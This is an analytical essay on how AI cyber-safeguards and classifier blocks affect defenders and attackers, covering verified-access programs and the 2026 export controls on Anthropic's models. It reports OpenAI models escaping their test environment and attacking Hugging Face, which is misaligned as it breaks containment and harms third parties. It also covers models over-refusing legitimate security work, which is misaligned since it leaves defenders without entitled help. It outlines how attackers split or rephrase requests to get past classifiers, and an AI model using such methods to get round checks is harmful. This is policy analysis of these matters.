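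It is unclear how much harm the blocks did. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, says switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, but its investigation was still much faster than a manual one would have been. Running its own model also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, telling Fortune that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an active incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue had a commercial reason to make that argument, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

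At first nobody knew who the attacker was. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that it turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment while taking the ExploitGym test. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the test. The incident is still good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but it doesn't show that criminals get around safeguards by choosing open models.

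### OpenCode

OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent. On 17 October 2026 it announced that attackers had broken into an older system overnight, affecting 1.4% of its online console's users, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). Some of those users stored API keys (passwords that let a program use an AI service) there.

Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, relays TechCrunch's view that OpenCode's scramble to respond shows how companies without verified access to less restricted models increasingly struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks. The article doesn't identify a request that a model refused, and its quotes from OpenCode are about the breach and refunds, so it is much weaker evidence than Hugging Face's description of its own investigation.

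### A log review that Fable could not finish

Besides writing about Hugging Face's refused investigation, Cisco Talos ran its own test. For *Choose your fighter*, it gave AI models about 80,000 log records from a simulated company and asked them to judge whether the records were real or synthetic. Talos chose this task because it requires much the same tools and reasoning as investigating a break-in and can be scored.

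Cisco Talos planned 20 reviews with Fable, but the model's safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. Half of the reviews were still missing after retries, so Talos left Fable out of its comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also has safeguards, completed every planned set of reviews.

A block rate of 68% is far above any rate Anthropic has published for general use. Every attempt used the same records, so a few suspicious lines could have triggered the classifier repeatedly, and the rate for other logs might be much lower. But Anthropic classes log analysis as benign, so nearly all of these blocks should count as mistakes.

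Cisco Talos probably tested Fable with its ordinary safeguards, even though it used an account in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic says the program covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models until October 2026, when it added Mythos. Fable is not on either list, so Talos's conclusion that Fable was unusable for this work even with relaxed safeguards is doubtful.

### A developer with a one-line fix

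In November 2026, an engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work after the engineer told it to go ahead. The engineer finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

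Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the Anthropic usage policy in force since 12 November allows people to test systems they own, and that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Cornelißen also notes that the post describes one person's experience and doesn't say which Claude model was involved.

It is also unclear from the post which step triggered the classifier. Writing the fix is benign, but proving that the flaw is real may require exploit validation, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt that work. techtipsy had run into the same obstacle before. When someone publishes an exploit for software that the engineer's service uses, the engineer needs to know whether an attacker could adapt it, and the most direct way to find out is to try adapting it.

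### What blocked users lose

Delay is the most obvious harm, but nobody has published a measurement of the time that wrongful blocks waste. In Cisco Talos's figures, the best-performing model took about 34 minutes and $55 to complete a set of four log reviews, so a block near the end of such a run could waste roughly half an hour. Talos's *Sorry, I can't help with that* adds that a refusal can halt an automated investigation until a person notices and steps in.

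Researchers have measured the loss from **fallback** much better. Mercor tested Fable 5 before and after a stricter classifier and found a drop of about 10 points on coding tasks. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of difficult programming tasks. If the classifier hands such a task to Opus 4.8 at the start, the user's chance of success falls by more than half. The user would lose much less on SWE-bench Pro, where the two models' scores were closer.

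No one has counted the flaws left unfixed because a model blocked the work. The engineer behind techtipsy fixed the flaw with another model, and Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability its attacker had used. People who gave up after a block would have had less reason to write about it, so we can't tell from the published cases how often people give up.

The evidence that users move to models without safeguards is also anecdotal, though first-hand. Besides the accounts from Hugging Face and techtipsy, Andrew Ng says in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his team recently had an experience similar to Hugging Face's. When such users leave, the original provider also loses the chance to notice if one of them turns out to be an attacker.

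Refusals may also help attackers directly, because a model's guardrails can indicate where a flaw lies, as CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

### What the same blocks prevent

Falling back to Opus 4.8 hurts an attacker much more than it hurts most programmers. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 almost never achieved arbitrary code execution, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, did so in nearly a third of its runs. When the classifier sends an exploit developer to Opus 4.8, the developer therefore loses nearly all of the stronger model's ability to attack a target like V8. For a programmer, the same switch means losing about a seventh of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Fable 5 would have solved.

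This advantage depends on the choice of fallback model. Opus 5 is a better programmer than Opus 4.8, but it is also far better at building exploits. If Anthropic used Opus 5 as the fallback, innocent users would lose less capability, but attackers would keep much more of it.

Blocks also slow attackers down. They have to rephrase requests, split them into harmless-looking pieces or switch to another model, which gives defenders more time to install a patch. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued after the Hugging Face incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily, as Forlini reports. His argument is good for log analysis, which GLM-5.2 did well, but weaker for exploit development, where GLM-5.2 was far behind the best American models.

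Defenders can also lose access when safeguards are too loose, because the developer may end up unable to offer the model to anyone. After researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, the export controls of June 2026 made the model unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks. Forlini adds that the government initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards.

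### A rough comparison of costs

One serious attack could do more damage than thousands of delays. Nobody has published the numbers needed to tell whether this happens often enough to justify a strict classifier.

Suppose the average attack does damage *D*. Blocking it prevents that damage only if the attacker would otherwise have succeeded and can't do so with another tool. Call the share of blocked attacks for which this is true *u*. It is closely related to uplift, which is what a model adds to what the attacker could already do. If the classifier makes *W* wrongful blocks for every correct one, and a wrongful block costs *B* on average, then blocking pays when

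$$uD > WB$$

In the earlier example, with 100 harmful sessions in a million, *W* is 101. Suppose a wrongful block usually wastes half an hour of a programmer's time, worth $30. If one wrongful block in 1,000 also hits a company during a break-in and does $100,000 of damage, the average cost of a wrongful block rises to about $130. The table shows how much damage the average attack would have to do for blocking to be worthwhile.

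| Average cost of a wrongful block (*B*) | Share of blocked attacks really prevented (*u*) | Blocking pays if the average attack does more than |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 50% | $6,000 |
| $30 | 1% | $300,000 |
| $130 | 50% | $26,000 |
| $130 | 1% | $1.3 million |

If only 10 sessions in a million were harmful, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher. The estimate therefore ranges from $6,000 to $13 million, depending on three guesses: how many users are attackers, how many of them a block stops, and how often a wrongful block happens during an emergency. The false positive rate also matters a lot, but a developer can estimate it from its own traffic. The programmer's hourly rate matters much less.

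Public records contain little information about any of the three. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 177 attacks between January and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. In 79 of them, the AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself. These figures are minimum counts. They don't show the share of harmful sessions on any service, because most attempts stopped by a classifier would never be published as incidents, and they don't show what the blocked attackers did next.

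The result of this comparison can vary by activity. *u* is probably close to zero for reading a log, because open models can already do this, but it may be much higher for exploiting a hardened browser. A developer could therefore be justified in blocking exploit development strictly, but not in applying the same margin to incident response.

The balance between wrongful blocks and attacks caught can also change with each step towards a stricter threshold. With the bell curves used earlier to explain the safety margin, moving the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 causes about nine times as many wrongful blocks per additional attack caught as moving it from 2.0 to 1.0. A small safety margin may therefore be justified even if widening it further is not.

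### Judging the person who asks

Verified access adds information about who sent a request, without changing how the classifier assesses its text. Suppose 5% of anonymous requests for a type of exploit are malicious, but only 0.1% of those from verified professionals are. A developer that blocks any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, as in the earlier example, should then refuse the anonymous users and help the verified ones, even when their requests are identical.

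A user can't supply this information just by claiming to be authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to AI models while defending computer systems in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mentions of authorisation, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7%.

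Current models may behave differently. Cornelißen advises users to explain that they are defending their own project, and thinks this improves their chances of getting help. Some caution was justified, though. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that attackers often mislead AI models by presenting their prompts as security testing. A provider that wants to rely on authorisation therefore has to check it outside the conversation.

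### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered verified users three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques |
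| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

Defense Access is meant for work like Hugging Face's log analysis and techtipsy's attempt to confirm a flaw. The target response time for this level is now much shorter than the seven business days Anthropic aimed for with all applicants earlier in October.

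At every level, Anthropic still bans the mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its list is not exhaustive, but it covers goals and effects more than techniques. For example, hiding from antivirus software is a prohibited use on Fable but isn't on the list.

Individual applicants need an original government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and must confirm that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, this means using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replacing API keys at least every seven days. Red Team applicants must also carry out background checks and use devices the organisation controls.

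Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, so techtipsy's objection that applicants lose any such exemption is only partly true. For everyone else, Cornelißen considers retention delicate because the stored conversations may describe vulnerabilities in the customer's own product.

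Anthropic warns approved members that they may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work their access level allows. It has not published how often this happens, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lost help the program restores.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI describes Daybreak, its main program for defenders, as a combination of its models, its coding agent Codex and tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities (*Daybreak*). In August 2026, the company divided the program into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for authorised vulnerability research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Moon (2026) reports that partners in the higher tier get the more advanced model (*OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

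In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Verified access to GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore removes nearly all of the restriction on requests of this kind.

The requests behind the 1.5% figure were advanced, and OpenAI presumably intends the standard model to refuse most of them, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refuses 98.5% of security work. The same model completed all of Talos's log reviews, so OpenAI's safeguards seem to have separated that defensive task from advanced offensive work better than Fable's did. However, Talos's logs were synthetic and may have contained less attack code than Hugging Face's.

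### Who is left out

A hobbyist can apply for Defense Access, but must have a paid Claude plan and provide identity documents. Anthropic doesn't offer the higher levels to individuals, so a student who wants to practise exploit development on an old version of a program can't get Red Team Access, even if the exercise is harmless.

Small security firms face more paperwork than large ones. A firm with no accreditation, industry membership or recent credit for a discovered vulnerability must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide recent evidence of its work, such as a test report or client reference. Approved firms need separate permission to use the program for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

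Other applicants may fail because of where they work or whom they serve. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Some defenders also cannot afford access. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. A small web shop is unlikely to qualify and may have no staff who could use the tools.

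Many people who need verified access will not have applied for it in time. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted four and a half days, so a company that applied after discovering a similar attack could spend much of it waiting for even the fastest decision. People doing product work that happens to involve a vulnerability, as the engineer behind techtipsy was, may not think of themselves as security professionals until a classifier blocks them.

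Cisco Talos proposes that organisations set up their own fallback, with software that detects a refusal and sends the request to an unrestricted model they control. It acknowledges that most security teams lack the hardware and staff to run a model. Renting an open-weight model, as techtipsy did, is easier, but a small team that does this gives up the stronger model and has to set its own rules for what the replacement may do.

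### Stolen and resold access

A thief who takes over a verified account also gains the trust given to its owner. In the earlier example, 0.1% of requests from verified professionals were malicious, well below the 1% at which blocking became worthwhile. If thieves controlled one verified session in 100, the malicious share would exceed 1%, and the developer would do better to treat verified users like everyone else.

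Criminals already steal ordinary AI access on a large scale. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) covers the theft from OpenCode. Some users then reported charges of more than $1,000, according to Сизов. Anthropic and Google disabled the keys they believed were exposed. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes criminals reselling hijacked accounts, including a case in which one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. A password alone offers limited protection because malware can copy a logged-in session, as eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports.

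Even experts can miss a theft for a long time. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a research group that tests AI models, accidentally exposed an API key through an app that an AI had largely written, according to The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens*. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* says nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for its usage, so it didn't receive a bill that could have alerted it to the theft.

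METR's key gave access only to generally available models, and none of the other stolen accounts is known to have had looser cyber safeguards. The main loss was therefore money. With a Red Team account, the thief could also have asked for working exploits.

That risk explains some of the requirements applicants dislike. A key that expires after seven days would have ended METR's loss sooner. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require authentication that a fake login page can't capture. Retaining data lets Anthropic look for a sudden change in how someone uses an account.

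Authorised users can also pass their access on. Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) relays a WIRED report that US officials worried about a South Korean telecom company's access to Mythos because of the company's alleged ties to China. The account is third-hand and describes a suspicion, not a proven leak. Anthropic tries to prevent resale by limiting what a security firm's clients can receive. In an approved managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model, and the client sees only the finished work, such as a report that staff have reviewed. This makes it harder for a client to use Mythos directly through the firm's account, but a small company without its own verified access has to pay someone else to use the model for it.

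## Can a restriction on a capability be coherent?

Verified access lets some users past a restriction, but someone still has to decide what to withhold from everyone else. A capability-level restriction specifies something a model must not be able to do, or must not help with, whoever asks. Fable's block on exploit development comes close to this. Some critics think the drawbacks of such rules are too great. Others argue that the rules make no sense in security, because there is no clear line between programming and attack, an attacker can ask for an exploit in small pieces, or another model will provide the same help anyway.

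A restriction is coherent if whoever applies it can tell what it covers and following it would serve its purpose. A restriction may meet this low standard and still do more harm than good.

### The missing line

One argument against these rules starts from the lack of a boundary:

1. A restriction makes sense only if a line separates what it forbids from what it permits.
2. Many small steps lead from "fix this crash" to "take control of this program", and no single step turns repair into attack.
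3. So no line exists, and the restriction makes no sense.

A user could ask why the photograph program crashes, then which bytes the caption overwrites, then whether anything important is stored there, then what would happen if those bytes held a memory address, and finally which address to use. Each question goes only a little further than the one before. A maintainer trying to judge how serious the crash is might ask the first four.

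Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Most people conclude that heaps exist but that the word "heap" has no sharp boundary. Similarly, a speed limit of 30 miles an hour makes sense even though driving at 31 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, because 90 is clearly more dangerous than 15 and the law has to set the limit somewhere.

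So the first premise is too strong. A restriction needs clear cases at both ends and a decision, perhaps partly arbitrary, about the cases in between. For memory bugs, adding a length check is clearly repair and building an exploit that escapes V8's sandbox is clearly offensive work. Getting from the first to the second takes a lot of skilled work.

This answer is weaker for simple web flaws such as the exposed invoices, which involve no long stretch of offensive work for a rule to forbid. It also doesn't help with the factory-password script, because that case depends on the owner's permission, which a classifier can't check.

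### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

Governments have already tried to restrict hacking tools by describing what they do. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use products should need an export licence. After the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments had used Western spyware against dissidents. Britain and France then negotiated the addition of items related to "intrusion software" to the group's list in 2013, according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018).

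The definition required intrusion software to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective measures. The software also had to either extract data or change a program's normal course so that the program ran instructions from outside. The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that worked with it, such as the spyware kits that companies sell to police forces, but not the software itself.

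Many defensive products fit that description too. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected that protective software often hooks into other programs and modifies their code. A 2015 proposal from the US Commerce Department made matters worse. It would have required licences for exporting commercial penetration testing products, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national. A researcher in Texas who had built an exploit to prove a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence before showing it to that company. An early commentary in Just Security had described how hard it was to write rules that covered spyware such as FinFisher but not vulnerability information or automatic updaters.

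The department withdrew the proposal after many objections, and the US asked the other members for narrower language. They refused in 2016 but agreed to several changes in December 2017. The new text covered software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of software designed to operate or communicate with it. It excluded updates authorised by a system's owner and technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) explains that the disclosure exemption covers communication with the people or organisations responsible for fixing a flaw.

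These two exemptions took into account the purpose of an exchange and the role of the people involved, without describing the technology any more precisely. The same proof of a flaw could therefore need a licence or not, depending on who received it and why. An AI company can't fix its own rules by copying the exemptions into a classifier, because exporters normally know who the recipient is, while a stranger's request usually doesn't show who sent it.

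In 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls on systems for monitoring internet traffic, a narrow set of products, and *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) reports that this change was widely accepted. The dispute was over intrusion software, where it proved hard to write a workable definition that separated defensive tools from intrusive ones. Even after the 2017 changes, Hinck thought the definition might cover legitimate tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response. The US did not put the amended controls into its own regulations until 2021.

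### Building a forbidden result from permitted parts

A second argument accepts that a rule can name a forbidden result, and denies that the rule can prevent it:

1. A restriction serves its purpose only if it stops the forbidden result.
2. An attacker can divide that result into parts, each of which the restriction permits.
3. The system applying the restriction judges each part separately.
4. So the restriction does not serve its purpose.

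In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. Many honest emails do the same. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model writing the email never sees, so the model could be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write emails at all.

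The first premise is again the weak point. A lock is useful even though a burglar with enough time can open it. A restriction can likewise be worthwhile if it makes an attack slower or more expensive, or prevents some attackers from carrying it out.

How much it adds to the cost depends on how suspicious the parts look. Suppose an attack requires 20 answers, the classifier blocks each request with probability *q*, and the attacker rephrases every blocked request until it gets through. The average number of requests is

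$$\frac{20}{1-q}$$

If the parts look like ordinary programming and *q* is 5%, the attacker needs about 21 requests, so the restriction barely matters. If the parts still look like an attack and *q* is 90%, the attacker needs 200 requests, and the classifier blocks 180 of them.

An account with 180 blocks would also stand out to anyone reviewing it, which is a reason to doubt the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that judging an account from hundreds of requests is much easier than judging requests one at a time. An attacker can make an account harder to judge by spreading the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

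The attacker also has to know which 20 questions to ask and how to combine the answers, which is a large part of an exploit developer's skill. A novice who can't do this loses most of the model's help, while an expert can still get it but needs more time.

That advantage shrinks if another model can divide up the attack. An attacker could have an unrestricted open-weight model plan the attack and send only the hardest pieces to a stronger, restricted one. The restriction would then work only if those pieces were recognisable as parts of an attack on their own. A request to forge V8's internal objects probably is, but a question about the order in which V8's compiler applies its optimisations is not, even though the answer could be just as important to the attack.

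### When the same help is available elsewhere

Other models also matter to a third argument:

1. A restriction makes sense only if it keeps something from attackers.
2. Attackers can get the same help from models or tools that nobody restricts.
3. So the restriction burdens only the people who obey it.

Export controls have long had this problem. Korzak notes that spyware companies can avoid licensing requirements by moving operations to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Attackers can switch AI models far more easily than a company can move.

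But the second premise is true of only some kinds of help. Open models can read an attacker's log well, for instance, while the best closed models have had a large lead in browser exploitation. A rule could therefore restrict only what a model adds. Let *F* be the set of flaws that Fable can find, and let *A*ₜ be the set that other widely available models can find at time *t*. The rule would forbid Fable from finding the flaws in

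$$B_t = F \setminus A_t$$

which means those in *F* but not in *A*ₜ.

This is essentially the "high-uplift" rule in the list of blocked and permitted uses that Anthropic published in July 2026. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It argued that defenders benefit from letting Fable 5 find and fix a flaw when many models can already find it.

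As other models improve, *A*ₜ grows and *B*ₜ shrinks, even if Fable stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that many Java programs use. In the example, someone gets past a model's safeguards and has the model find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other model or tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the bypass would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a bypass that produced the same output would get the lowest score on the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies. The scale gives that score to any bypass that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools.

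Log4Shell is still dangerous despite the low score. An attacker can use it to break into a server that nobody has updated since 2021, but doesn't need Fable to find the vulnerability.

A rule that changes over time can still be coherent. Wassenaar's members regularly revise their technical limits. The revision that narrowed the intrusion software controls also raised one performance threshold for computers from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops, a measure of computing speed, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists*. But computing speed is much easier to measure than the set of flaws that every other model can find.

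Under the high-uplift rule, how long one company's restriction lasts also depends on its least cautious capable competitor. If three companies have models that can find a certain kind of flaw and all three block that use, the ability is not widely available, so each has a reason to keep blocking it. Once a fourth company releases open weights with the same ability, that reason disappears for all of them.

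### Applying the rule to a single request

When a maintainer asks Fable to look for flaws in a program, nobody yet knows what it will find. It could be a missing length check that any model would notice or a flaw that only Fable could find, so a classifier can't apply the high-uplift rule by reading the request.

A classifier that checks the output could wait until Fable reports a flaw, but it would then have to judge whether another model could have found it. Running other models on the same code would be expensive, and their failures would prove little. If a weaker model finds the flaw in 5% of its runs, the chance that it misses the flaw 20 times in a row is

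$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

It would take 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. An attacker who could afford a few hundred runs would almost certainly find the flaw with the weaker model. So whether a model can find a flaw depends partly on how much someone is willing to spend on runs.

In practice, a classifier would have to rely on signs of difficulty, such as a flaw that depends on several distant parts of a program. Anthropic's policy is consistent with this approach, since it also aims to block very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can identify. A developer could test several models on a few hundred undisclosed flaws, see which kinds only its own model finds, and train the classifier to block them. The rule is coherent as a way to set policy, but a classifier can only estimate whether a single request falls under it.

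Even with a perfect classifier, the rule would withhold from maintainers the findings they are least able to get elsewhere. It would have blocked discoveries like the old FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found, and FFmpeg's maintainers would have received an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, instead. Opus 4.8 is itself widely available, so any flaw that the rule covers is one that Opus 4.8 would probably miss.

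The source-code rule that Anthropic introduced with Opus 5 doesn't require a classifier to guess what other models could find.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic published the high-uplift rule just after a dispute with the US government in which both sides argued about uplift. Ten days before the controls, an executive order had called for a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release on 9 June and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

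Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

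The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official as saying the administration had spent hours, starting early that day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and didn't explain the threat. Early that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the US, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after realising that the company would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

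**The government's reasons.** In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, instead said that a trusted partner had found the bypass, Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the administration had then acted reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Officials also told Fox Business that the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked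 to concerns about Chinese access* adds a report that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

These reasons support different restrictions. The controls also covered Mythos 5, which approved users already had with fewer safeguards. Fear of foreign access explains that, but a flaw in Fable's safeguards doesn't. However, a better classifier on Fable would not stop a spy with a Mythos account.

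Anthropic said that the Amazon researchers had obtained only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones. The eight other models it tested on the one exploit demonstration could all produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and in its announcement it didn't report the number of attempts or whether the models had hints.

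Outside experts largely agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter arguing that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). More than 100 people had signed by the time SecurityWeek reported on the letter and quoted their view that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many signatories used AI models in their own security work, so they had an interest in regaining access, but they also knew what the alternatives could do.

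If Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit, blocking Fable from producing it did not keep it from attackers. The bypass could still have been dangerous if it unlocked other capabilities, which also worried officials. Anthropic said that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while officials said that it exposed all of them. Anthropic named the models it had tested and had outside support, whereas the officials quoted by Fox Business gave no test results. The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic, though the government may have had classified evidence that it could not share.

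Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The government could have answered coherently that a model with unusually strong hacking skills needs unusually reliable safeguards, so a bypass that would be trivial on GPT-5.5 was serious on Fable. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he gave no findings and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI.

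**How the controls ended.** Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington within two days, but the talks stalled on 16 June. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities without a licence, after deciding that appropriate safeguards against diversion were in place. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily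 strong.

The new classifier makes more sense as a wider safety margin than as a way to limit uplift. It stopped Fable from doing something that much weaker models could still do, and it interrupted ordinary coding more often. But a future bypass would have to go further to reach Fable's unique abilities.

The legal basis for the controls was also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how people use Fable. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring licences for dealings with particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of a ban on every foreign national unprecedented. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, said that the government's handling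 of AI showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### Does safety depend on the model or on its context?

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that both the classifier and the export controls put the restriction in the wrong place. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe from misuse without specifying who is using it and where. The model lacks that information, so restrictions built into it will both miss misuse and refuse innocent requests. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can misuse. They think most defenses belong where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links for phishing. For software flaws, this would mean faster patching and better-protected networks.

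Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, made a similar case during the June dispute. He said he had used a less powerful Claude model in a demonstration to take over a machine with ransomware, and argued that the government should focus on strengthening systems instead of policing models.

The model affects whether an exploit works, even though context determines whether the exploit is part of a penetration test or a crime. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 succeeded far more often than Opus 4.8 against the same vulnerabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such differences by recommending that policymakers assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. When they wrote, they considered the marginal risk of open models low for automated vulnerability detection. The same method could give a very different result for exploit development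 with a Mythos-class model.

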